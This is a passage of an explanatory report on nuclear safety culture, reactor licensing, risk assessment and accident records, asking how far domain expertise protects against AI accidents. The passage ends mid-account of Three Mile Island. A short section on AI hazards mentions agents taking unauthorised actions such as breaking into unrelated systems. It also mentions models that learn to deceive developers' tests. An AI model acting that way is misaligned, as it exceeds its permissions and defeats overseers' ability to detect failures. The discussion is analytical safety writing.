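# Safety culture in nuclear engineering, software and AI, and how far expert competence protects against AI accidents

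## What do "safety culture" and "AI hazard" mean?

A software company can release a test version of a program, wait for users to report faults, and fix them the following week. AI developers started out working this way. The operator of a nuclear reactor can't, because the first sign of a fault might be a release of radioactive material. The operator has to show that the plant is safe before it starts, then keep it safe for decades with staff who are sometimes tired, new to the job or behind schedule. Safety culture is the nuclear industry's name for the shared habits and priorities that decide whether safety comes first when it conflicts with output or speed. Engineers in a few other fields also can't wait for faults to show up in use. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can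 do), describes a space-probe sensor that had to work on its first trip into the sun's corona.

### Where the term came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Two years later the panel made safety culture a fundamental management principle, still without defining it. By the end of the decade people in the industry were using the term, although nobody could check a plant against it without a definition.

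INSAG tried to fix this in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4. It defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear plant safety questions get "the attention warranted by their significance".

In this definition, "characteristics and attitudes" covers both the arrangements that managers set up (reporting lines, training, enough staff) and the state of mind of the people who work within them. INSAG held that good procedures are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically. "Overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with other goals, and INSAG expected an operator's written policy to put it above production and project schedules. "Warranted by their significance" means that attention should be in proportion to an issue's importance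 for safety, so a crew that gave a dripping tap and a stuck safety valve the same attention would also fall short.

INSAG expected the reply "But this is what we do already", so it looked for outward signs of the attitudes it could not see, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker way is available, whether managers pay bonuses on output alone, and how many repair orders are waiting.

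Other bodies have since reworded the definition. The *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers to values and behaviours that come from a joint commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The IAEA's own definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) quotes from a 2016 IAEA document, covers "protection and safety" in general, whereas INSAG-4 named only nuclear plant safety. *Improving Safety Culture During the Construction Phase of Nuclear New Build Projects* (2025), a study by the engineering firm Amentum for the British nuclear regulator, traces a parallel line of research on "safety climate", which began in 1980 with the question of how important employees think safe conduct is at their workplace. The study found no definition of safety climate that everyone accepts. It also cites the psychologist James Reason, who divided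 safety culture into five parts (an informed, reporting, learning, just and flexible culture). The study sums up the wary attitude that his ideal requires as "not forgetting to be afraid".

The definitions differ more in emphasis than in substance. Most organisations will put safety first when it requires no sacrifice, so their safety culture shows most clearly when safety conflicts with the schedule.

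### Three traits from the American list

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the US nuclear industry's own body for raising standards, separate from the regulator, the NRC. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) lists ten traits, each with several more specific attributes. The NRC's list has nine traits and omits decision-making. Three of INPO's ten traits matter most for what follows, and none of the three is specific to reactors.

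A *questioning attitude* means that people keep challenging what they see and assume, and stop when conditions are uncertain. INSAG-4 lists questions a worker should ask before starting a task, including whether anything is unusual, what could go wrong, and what to do if it does. For example, a parent about to pour a child's medicine shows this attitude by rereading the label when the bottle looks different from the last one. Usually the pharmacy has only changed its supplier, but the new medicine could be twice as strong.

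The *decision-making* trait includes what INPO calls a conservative bias. Somebody has to establish that an action is safe before going ahead; it is not up to the doubters to prove it unsafe before anyone stops. Think of a walker at the edge of a frozen lake. One walker crosses because nobody has shown that the ice is thin. Another stays on the bank until somebody has measured it. They have exactly the same information about the ice, and only the burden of proof differs. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer applies the rule to whole plants in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025): mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot assure to the required level of confidence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI. The essay gives its author's own views, and he wants a halt to the most advanced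 AI development.)

An *environment for raising concerns* is one in which staff can report a problem without fear of retaliation. Suppose a garage apprentice realises that he may not have tightened the wheel nuts on a car that has already left. If the last apprentice who admitted a mistake lost his job, this one may well keep quiet. INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as something to learn from and warned against punishments that lead people to hide them, though it still supported discipline for gross negligence and repeated failings. That balance is hard to find, and workers and inspectors on British nuclear projects told Amentum that "no blame" policies made it difficult to stop bad working habits.

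### Four things that people confuse

"Nuclear safety" can refer to engineering, culture, regulation or the accident record. A valve that is open during normal operation but has to close in an emergency can illustrate the differences.

Safety engineering is the work of choosing a valve, adding a second behind it in case the first sticks, and calculating how often both will fail together. Safety culture shows in whether a technician who finds the valve stiff on the evening before a restart reports it, and whether her manager thanks her and delays the restart. Safety regulation is the law and the inspectors who enforce it, with the power to demand a test or forbid the plant to run. The accident record is a count of what has gone wrong so far, which may well be zero for this valve because no emergency has yet required it to work.

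The MIRI essay calls a fault of this sort a hidden failure. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but doesn't notice a flat spare until it is needed. A plant can therefore have a spotless record despite a stuck valve or a poor safety culture.

Regulation and culture are also easy to confuse. Inspectors can look for signs of a weak culture, but they cannot order a crew to be curious. The NRC issued its traits as an expectation in a policy statement, and noted in a brochure that it had not developed them for inspections (NRC, 2012). Its oversight still takes culture into account. After damage to the reactor vessel head was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the commission revised its oversight so that inspectors could better detect signs of a weak culture.

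The strength of the link between safety culture and accidents is harder to establish than INPO or the NRC suggests. The NRC cites assessments of American incidents involving radioactive materials, in power plants, fuel factories, hospitals and industry, in which weak safety culture either caused the event or made it worse. The causes included perceived production pressure, poor communication and the lack of a questioning attitude. But because these assessments start from incidents, they don't show how many sites had the same pressure and poor communication without an incident. Amentum's review of research on construction found that researchers also struggle to separate cause from effect, because so many factors act together. It is reasonable to believe that culture matters for accidents, but neither the quality of a plant's culture nor its accident record is a reliable guide to the other.

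### Three kinds of AI hazard

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers increasingly connect such models to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and let them work through a task in many steps. The resulting system is called an agent.

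Leading AI systems can do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports this finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts. A colleague who can solve hard problems in reactor physics can presumably also read a gauge, but a language model's success at a hard task doesn't show that it can do an easier one.

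An AI hazard is a way that an AI system, or people's reliance on it, can contribute to serious harm. There are three kinds.

*Tool error* is a wrong answer from an AI tool used in a hazardous plant. For example, a maintenance assistant might put the wrong valve number into a work instruction, or a monitoring program might report that a pump is healthy while its bearing wears out. The tool need not be powerful or a language model. Nearly all of the danger comes from the plant, since the same mistake in a shopping app would only lead to a refund.

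*Harmful reliance* is a change for the worse in people and organisations caused by relying on AI. After years of letting software draft their procedures, a group of engineers may have no one left who can write one. A manager who sees no corrections for months may decide that the second reviewer is a waste of money. Harmful reliance also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. These changes are difficult to notice because they can happen even when the software is right every time.

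*Dangerous models* are AI systems that are themselves the source of the danger, either through misuse, such as preparing a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or through unauthorised actions, such as an agent breaking into a computer system unrelated to its task. They can cause harm even outside a hazardous plant. The MIRI essay describes a version of the flat spare tyre for these models. Developers can catch some bad behaviour with tests that give a model a reason to deceive them, but training the model to pass those tests may also teach it to deceive better, so that they no longer see the failure.

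The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Tool error corresponds to the reliability problems that the report lists under malfunctions. Harmful reliance is closest to what the report calls risks to human autonomy, a systemic risk, although a control-room crew losing its skills is a smaller and more local problem than that phrase suggests. The dangerous models category covers both malicious use and loss of control, which the report treats as a malfunction.

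To judge how far expert competence protects against these hazards, it is more useful to ask who is in a position to catch the problem than to use the panel's division, which suits a survey of what AI might do to society. An experienced reactor operator knows the plant and may well spot a wrong valve number. The operator is less well placed to catch harmful reliance, because it wears away the operator's own skill. Twenty years in a control room teach a person very little about whether a language model would help a stranger design a pathogen. The hazards also combine in practice. The wrong valve number does its damage in the year after the manager let the second reviewer go, when that reviewer might have caught it.

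### The two claims

In this report, a domain expert is someone with training and experience in a hazardous field, such as reactor operation, aviation or medicine, but not in AI.

The first is that expert competence protects against AI accidents, because competent people in critical fields will notice when an AI system is wrong and stop the error before it does harm. This idea has a respected precedent in INSAG-4, which traces almost every problem at a nuclear plant to human error of some sort but adds that "the human mind is very effective in detecting and eliminating potential problems". People who have spent their careers working with alarms and gauges have some reason to think they would catch a bad answer from a computer.

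INSAG attached conditions, though. Staff need to understand the consequences of mistakes as well as the steps of the procedure, because otherwise a safety issue may not get the attention it deserves. In 1991 the panel also suggested that design organisations bring in outside specialists when they lack experience of a new technology, and it gave software design as the example. So INSAG, which wrote the standard definition of safety culture, did not assume that competence with reactors carries over to computers. Expert competence may turn out to protect against tool error but not against dangerous models, and a single verdict on "AI accidents" would hide that difference.

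The other claim is that domain experts underrate AI hazards. To underrate a risk is to rate it lower than it is, or at least lower than some standard, so a survey of experts can't settle the claim without a standard to compare their ratings with.

Reliability engineers working on ordinary machinery usually have years or decades of failure data, along with detailed models of how one fault leads to another. If an engineer says that a type of pump fails once in a hundred years, but maintenance records show one failure every ten years, anyone can see that she underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. The MIRI essay points out that AI companies have benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) instead of the operating history a refinery has, and that there is no history at all for the worst outcomes.

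AI specialists' opinions might serve as a substitute, but they differ widely. The MIRI essay cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. The essay puts the true figure much higher and acknowledges that others disagree. If a nuclear engineer put it at one in a thousand, she would be far below the survey median, but the median only summarises opinion, and there is no failure record to show which estimate is wrong.

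People can also rate a risk correctly and accept it. NASA's limit for a single crewed mission, according to the same essay, is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 in 100. Astronauts who fly anyway have not necessarily underrated the risk. Likewise, an expert who is unconcerned about an AI tool might have judged the risk well and decided the benefit was worth it, or might never have thought about the risk.

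A more workable standard is the one experts already apply to their own equipment. Before an engineer lets a new pump into a safety system, she wants to know how it fails, how often, how anyone would notice, and what backup there is when it does. If she would accept an AI tool for the same job because of a good demonstration, she is underrating the hazard by her own standard, whatever the right probability of extinction may be. This standard works well for tool error and tolerably for harmful reliance. It helps less with dangerous models, since the engineer may never have to approve the model that does the harm.

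## How does a nuclear plant show that it is safe to run?

The questions an engineer asks about a new pump are roughly the ones a company has to answer about a whole reactor before it may run it. In the United States the company answers them in writing. It sends the NRC a preliminary safety analysis report when it applies to build, and a final one when it applies to operate. The final report describes the equipment, how the staff will run it, and which accidents the plant can withstand. (Under a newer procedure the company can apply for both permissions at once. It then has to pass a list of inspections and tests, fixed in advance, before it loads fuel.)

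NRC engineers and the outside specialists of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards both review the report. The committee dates from 1957, and the NRC is now narrowing the committee's reviews, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, prepared with INPO, states that the licence holder has primary responsibility for a plant's safety, and approval doesn't transfer that responsibility to the regulator.

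### Barriers around the fuel

Nearly all of a reactor's danger lies in the radioactive material that builds up inside its fuel. The basic way to keep it there is defence in depth, which means using successive layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. For American plants, the legal starting point is the General Design Criteria, which include a chapter on barriers. The full list is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

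The first barrier is the fuel. Pellets of uranium oxide, a ceramic, trap most of the radioactive products of fission, and sealed metal tubes hold the pellets. Criterion 10 requires enough margin for the fuel to stay within its design limits in normal running and in mishaps that an operator should expect at least once in the plant's life, such as losing all power from the grid. The next barrier is the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water around the fuel. Criterion 14 requires them to have "an extremely low probability of abnormal leakage". The outermost barrier is the containment, usually a thick concrete building with a steel lining, which must stay "essentially leak-tight" for as long as an accident requires. Pipes pass through its wall, so the criteria require valves that can seal them. An automatic valve that loses power must move to the safer position.

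These barriers only last if something keeps the fuel cool. A reactor goes on producing heat after the control rods have stopped the chain reaction, because radioactive material in the fuel is still decaying. At first this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a large reactor that is roughly 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. So the plant still needs pumps, water and electricity after it has stopped generating its own electricity.

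It also makes the three barriers less independent than they look in a diagram, because one long power cut can threaten all of them. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel tubes split, molten fuel can melt through the vessel, and heat and gas build up inside the containment.

Designers therefore add layers of protection that respond when something goes wrong. Criterion 11 requires a core whose physics tends to damp a rapid rise in the nuclear reaction. An automatic protection system has to detect trouble and start the right equipment without waiting for a person. Emergency pumps and backup power come next. The last layer is the emergency plan for people living nearby. The operator has to estimate how long it would take to evacuate the area within about ten miles of the plant. It has to update the estimate after every ten-yearly census, or sooner if population growth would lengthen the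 evacuation by 25 per cent or half an hour, whichever is less.

### Accidents that designers have to assume

A design-basis accident is one that designers have to assume will happen, and then show that the plant can survive within set limits. For the cooling system the assumed accidents go up to a complete break of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends. For earthquakes, floods and storms, designers start from the worst that anyone has recorded around the site and add a margin, because the records may be short or inaccurate. (Japanese designers, working under their own rules, left too little margin at Fukushima.)

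Under the single-failure criterion, designers have to assume that something else fails in addition to the accident. If the big pipe breaks and one of the emergency pumps then doesn't start, the remaining equipment still has to cool the core. The plant has to cope with any such failure, however unlikely. Several failures with the same cause count as one, so if a burst water main could flood two pumps in the same room, the plant has to cope without both.

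A protection system with two measuring channels would meet the criterion until a technician took one out for testing. A fault in the other would then leave the reactor unprotected. Criterion 21 covers this case, and many plants have four channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in if the power fails.

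A spare that is identical to the original may well have the same weakness. The criteria deal with this partly by calling for diversity, meaning different designs or working principles for the same job. Criterion 26 requires two independent means of controlling the nuclear reaction, only one of which may depend on rods. But the introduction to the criteria, which date from 1971, still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need more work. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent power lines from the grid but allows them to share a switchyard.

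The rules were also written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. An NRC study concluded in 2002 that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other reactors. The rest would need changing or replacing, because those reactors can fail in different ways.

### From event tree to core damage

The single-failure criterion ignores how often failures happen, so it treats a plant that can survive one failure but not two the same whether a second failure is common or extremely rare. Probabilistic risk assessment tries to fill this gap by using the failure rates of parts and people to calculate how likely accidents are.

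Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety function may work or fail. One branch might be whether the emergency pumps start, and the next, if they don't, whether the crew connects another source of water in time. Each path through the tree ends with either a cool core or a damaged one. To estimate the probability of a branch, analysts draw a fault tree, working backwards from a failure such as "no pump starts" to the combinations of flat batteries, worn bearings and wrongly closed valves that could cause it. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for all the paths that end in damage, from all the initiating events, to get the core damage frequency.

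Core damage doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because the containment may hold. So analysts extend the tree to estimate the large early release frequency, which covers releases large and fast enough to reach people before they can evacuate. The US benchmarks are about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. The NRC uses them as guidelines, mainly for judging proposed changes, and not as legal limits. If every plant were exactly at the core damage benchmark, a fleet of 100 reactors, which is close to the American number, would damage a core about once a century on average.

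Two emergency pumps are enough to show how the calculation works and where it can go badly wrong. Either pump can do the job alone, and each fails to start on 1 demand in 100. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that also stops the other pump. Perhaps the same technician put the wrong grease in both. Analysts call this a common-cause failure: one cause that disables several supposedly independent protections at once. Of the 1 in 100, a tenth is shared:

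0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The other nine-tenths, 0.009 for each pump, are still independent, and both pumps fail that way with a chance of

0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.

Adding the two probabilities gives 0.001081, or about 1.1 in 1,000. This is about eleven times as often as before, although neither pump is less reliable. Someone who tested each pump separately would find 1 failure in 100 in both cases, and so could not tell which kind of plant it was.

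Adding a third identical pump hardly helps, because the shared cause can stop all three. The table simplifies by assuming that it always does, though in practice one pump sometimes keeps working.

| Emergency pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of the identical pumps' failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
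| Three identical | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two identical, and one of another design that fails 1 time in 20 | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 18,500 |

A third identical pump would make the system a hundred times safer if the pumps failed independently, but because a shared cause can disable them all, it removes less than a tenth of the risk. A pump of another design, such as one driven by steam instead of electricity, is far more useful even if it fails five times as often, provided it doesn't share their weakness.

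Putting the two identical pumps back into an event tree shows how the shared cause affects the plant's total. Suppose the grid fails once in 20 years, and when both pumps fail the crew can't rig up another water supply in 1 case in 10. With independent pumps, this path leads to core damage 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 times a year, or once in 2 million years. With the shared cause, it does so about once in 185,000 years. The path's share of the 1 in 10,000 benchmark rises from half a per cent to more than 5 per cent, and a full assessment has many paths.

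These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Pumps start often enough for operators to know roughly how often one fails. Two pumps failing together from the same cause is much rarer, so the most important estimate is based on the least data. A worse problem is that the total omits any path to core damage that nobody thought to include. The result is probably more trustworthy as a ranking of risks than as a number. Two teams might differ by a factor of three on a plant's core damage frequency and still agree that the pump room needs a flood door.

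### Keeping the plant the same as the paperwork

All of this analysis describes the plant in the documents, which differs from the real one if the contractor fitted a cheaper valve or somebody left a bolt loose. American law deals with this through 18 quality assurance criteria, known as Appendix B, which cover everything from design and purchasing to repairs.

Much of Appendix B requires a second person to check the work. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, though that person may work for the same organisation, and someone other than the welder must inspect a weld. Work stops at agreed "hold points" until a named representative allows it to continue. Companies must keep parts traceable, calibrate measuring instruments, and tag valves and switches so that nobody operates them by mistake. Quality staff must have direct access to managers who can act, and enough independence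 from cost and schedule to raise problems when safety conflicts with either.

Rules like these can turn into a routine. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American campaigning group, studied problems at plants it was monitoring from November 1996 to January 1998. According to UCS (2019), the plants' internal auditors found none of the more than 200 problems reported in a year. Workers found some, NRC inspectors found others, and some became obvious when equipment broke. The data are old, and any defects that auditors caught early may never have reached the reports. Even so, this is a poor result for the auditors, and it suggests why plants don't rely on one kind of checker.

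A plant that matches its documents when it opens will gradually depart from them as staff replace parts and rewrite procedures, perhaps thousands of times over forty years. The NRC couldn't approve every change without halting the plant, but letting the operator decide everything would make the original licence pointless. The compromise is a rule called 50.59, after its number in the regulations.

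Under this rule, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out, the operator first checks a proposed change against eight tests. If the change meets any of them, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC *before* making it. Four of the tests ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in

- the frequency of an accident that the safety report already covers,
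- the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions,
- the consequences of such an accident, or
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

Two more questions are whether the change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated. The last two cover changes to the design limits of a barrier such as the fuel tubes or the containment, and departures from the approved methods of calculation. If none applies, and the change doesn't affect the operating limits in the licence, the operator may go ahead. It must record why no amendment was needed and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

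Suppose an engineer wants to replace the old electrical controllers on the two emergency pumps with a new digital model. Each new controller is more reliable than the old one, but both run the same program, so a single mistake in it could stop both pumps at once. If the safety report doesn't cover that failure, the operator has to get permission before making the change, however well the new controller did in tests.

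The word "minimal" is open to interpretation. When the NRC revised the rule in 1999, its staff defined it numerically for the consequences of accidents. An increase counted as minimal if it used up no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the existing calculated value and the regulatory guideline, and the result didn't exceed any stricter value for that particular accident. If the calculated radiation dose was 5 units and the guideline 25, the operator could add up to 2 units without asking the NRC. One commenter in the NRC's papers objected that nobody had properly justified the 10 per cent, even though staff and industry agreed on it, and also raised the handling of repeated small changes. Ten changes in a row, each using a tenth of the remaining gap, would raise the dose from 5 units to about 18, unless a stricter value applied. The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing,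 Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would go further and let operators use calculated risk figures to show that a change is minimal.

### An ordinary day at the plant

Control-room operators at American plants must pass a written examination and a practical test to get a personal licence from the NRC. Much of their training takes place in a simulator, a working copy of the control room connected to a computer model of the reactor. Crews rehearse pipe breaks and power cuts that they will probably never see in the real plant, and they return to the simulator for as long as they hold their licences. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexible licensing of control-room staff among the changes the NRC proposed in September 2026.

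Even an operator with twenty years' experience works from written procedures and within the technical specifications, which are written limits that form part of the plant's licence. They set, for example, how many emergency pumps must be ready while the reactor is running. If one of two is out of service, the crew typically has 72 hours to restore it, and after that they must shut the reactor down. People set these limits years earlier, when they were rested and had no production target to meet, so a tired crew under pressure from a manager doesn't have to judge whether one pump is probably enough.

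Written procedures don't cover every situation, so the rules also let the crew use their own judgment. Operators may shut the reactor down when they judge that it isn't safe, without first asking the company's commercial side. There is a strong temptation to wait, because a shutdown loses sales. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth nearly $1 million at $40 each. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator may even approve a step that breaks the terms of the licence, if the public needs protection at once and no permitted action would provide it. The industry trusts its experts, but gives them much more freedom to make the plant safer than to keep it running.

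Staff record small defects in condition reports. If a technician notices a few drops of oil under an emergency pump, she writes one, and a licensed operator checks whether the pump could still do its job. Managers then rank the report by its importance for safety. Most reports end in a routine repair. The legal basis for this system is Criterion XVI of Appendix B, on corrective action, which requires plants to identify and correct defects promptly. For significant defects, plants must also find the cause, prevent a repetition and inform management.

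A large plant can produce thousands of these reports in a year, nearly all of them routine. They are most useful when compared with each other. If three pumps have leaked oil since spring and all three have seals from the same batch, staff who compare the reports can find the common cause before it stops two pumps at once. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a plant with very few may have very few defects or staff who have stopped writing them down.

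The NRC also has its own resident inspectors, usually at least two, who work at the plant full time. They can walk into the control room unannounced, sit in on meetings and read the condition reports. The NRC moves them to another site after some years, because inspectors who stay too long may begin to see the plant as its staff do.

### Why competitors let each other inspect

Utilities also check each other for mistakes through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry set up INPO nine months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended such a body.

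INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, and many of its members work at other plants. The team spends a couple of weeks watching people do their jobs, compares what it sees with standards that the industry helped to write, and grades the plant. INPO keeps the detailed findings confidential, but the chief executives of the other companies learn the grades, so an executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face peers who understand what it means.

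Companies put up with this mainly because, as the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains, the industry recognised that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". An airline can gain passengers after a rival's crash, but a nuclear company can hardly gain from a rival's meltdown, because the public and the regulator will ask whether its own reactors are any different.

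Utilities also have a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that this made plants the insurers of each other, and that utilities understood this only after Three Mile Island. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

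It is hard to say how much INPO adds to safety, because nobody has run a similar fleet without it. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits two decades of better performance to INPO, the NRC, the utilities' own culture and the use of risk assessment together. Devanney credits INPO's experienced plant operators and gives the NRC's inspectors no credit. He may be right that people who have run a plant know better where to look. But INPO can't suspend a licence, and its members pay for it. When a White House commission considered a similar body for the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman wanted that body in addition to strong federal regulation.

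### The British safety case

British regulators expect much the same engineering as American ones but ask for a different kind of proof. American rules are fairly prescriptive, so much of the applicant's job is to show that the plant complies with each one. British law gives operators a broad duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and they have to argue that they have done so. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

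Fire safety in a theatre illustrates the difference between a prescriptive code and a safety case. An inspector with a prescriptive code checks that the exits are at least a certain width and that the doors resist fire for an hour. An inspector reading a safety case wants the owner to show that a full audience can get out before the smoke reaches them. The owner might do this with wider exits, fewer seats or better alarms, but has to defend the choice. The code is easier to check and leaves less room for argument, but it can miss a danger its writers never encountered, such as a new kind of stage curtain that burns in seconds.

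A good safety case starts with a claim, for example that the core will stay cool if the grid fails. The case then divides this into smaller claims about pumps, power and crew, each with its own evidence. A reader can then see where the argument is weak. If the claim about the pumps depends on the assumption that they fail independently, an assessor from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can ask what supports it. The operator has to keep the case up to date as the plant changes.

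The method depends heavily on the skill of both the operator's engineers and the assessor. The operator wants the reactor to run, so its engineers may collect evidence that it is safe and look less hard for evidence that it isn't. Only an assessor who knows the technology well, and has the time, is likely to notice what they left out. Assessors may have less time in future, because the government wants to cut the review of a new reactor design from three or four years to two without weakening safety requirements, according to UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*.

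The British and American approaches overlap. British assessors judge a safety case against published principles and numerical targets, and an American final safety analysis report contains plenty of argument. In both countries, the company that wants to run the reactor must show that it is safe.

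## Has nuclear safety culture worked, and where did its experts misjudge the danger?

A safety report or safety case is partly a prediction that serious accidents will be rare, and commercial reactors have now run long enough to compare that prediction with events. The rate of core-melt accidents is their number divided by the reactor-years of operation, but people who have calculated it get answers that differ by more than a factor of three, largely because they count different things.

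### Counting core melts

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, took eight core melts from two published lists and dropped the four in military or experimental reactors. That left a British power reactor near Dumfries in 1967, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting counted one accident because the same tsunami caused all three melts. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, so the rate was

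4 ÷ 14,766 = about 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year.

Four core melts are a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 reactor-years. The IAEA listed 417 reactors in July 2026. At the central rate, a fleet of that size would have a core melt about every nine years, with an interval of three and a half to 32 years.

Other sources count accidents differently and get different rates. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, counts only the three famous accidents. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana, who counts each Fukushima reactor separately. *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, by the university project Visualizing Energy, includes experimental reactors and gives the highest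 figure.

| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | just over 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, plus the 1967 British accident | 4 | 14,766 | about 1 in 3,700 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and each Fukushima reactor separately | 5 | nearly 15,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| All core damage, experimental reactors included | 10 | 19,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |

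A government estimating how often to expect an emergency should count Fukushima once, while the owner of one reactor estimating the chance that its core melts should count Fukushima's three meltdowns separately. The lists may also be incomplete. The World Nuclear Association mentions a partial core melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 that isn't among Rose and Sweeting's eight. Governments report incidents to the IAEA, but the public can see those reports for only 12 months.

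The American benchmark is 1 core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about one and a half core melts would be expected worldwide by the end of 2011, but there were four. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) makes a similar comparison, with three to five events against about one expected. If the benchmark were the true rate, four or more core melts would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the gap is suggestive but weak evidence that the true rate was higher.

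The record proves even less about the reactors running today, because it combines a British reactor of the 1960s, a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and plants that their owners have since partly rebuilt. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) also reports a defence from specialists in risk assessment. They say that many of the calculations cover only normal running and faults that start inside the plant, so a record that includes a tsunami is the wrong test for them. That is fair to the method, but people who live near a plant presumably want to know the risk from tsunamis as well.

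The accident rates claimed for the newest reactor designs are too low to check against operating experience. Vendors claim one core damage accident per 1.6 million or 2 million reactor-years, and 417 reactors would need about 2,400 years to accumulate even one million reactor-years.

### A prediction from 1975

The NRC published the first full calculation of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the hundred reactors that Americans expected to have by 1980, this meant about a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

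The study covered American plants, so Chernobyl isn't evidence against it. By the end of 2011, American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years, with one core melt in a commercial plant. The study's rate predicts 0.19 core melts over that many reactor-years. If that rate were right, the chance of at least one core melt would be about one in six.

The NRC had doubts about the study well before the operating record gave any grounds for them. It asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The panel couldn't say whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

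Yet the study had also ranked small leaks and human error high among the causes of core melts, above the huge pipe break that the rules mainly addressed. Two months after the NRC's withdrawal, a small leak and human error melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island: the wrong accident

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut itself down, as it should, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the crew thought it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but the crew cut back the emergency cooling because one gauge seemed to show too much water and they had been trained to fear overfilling.

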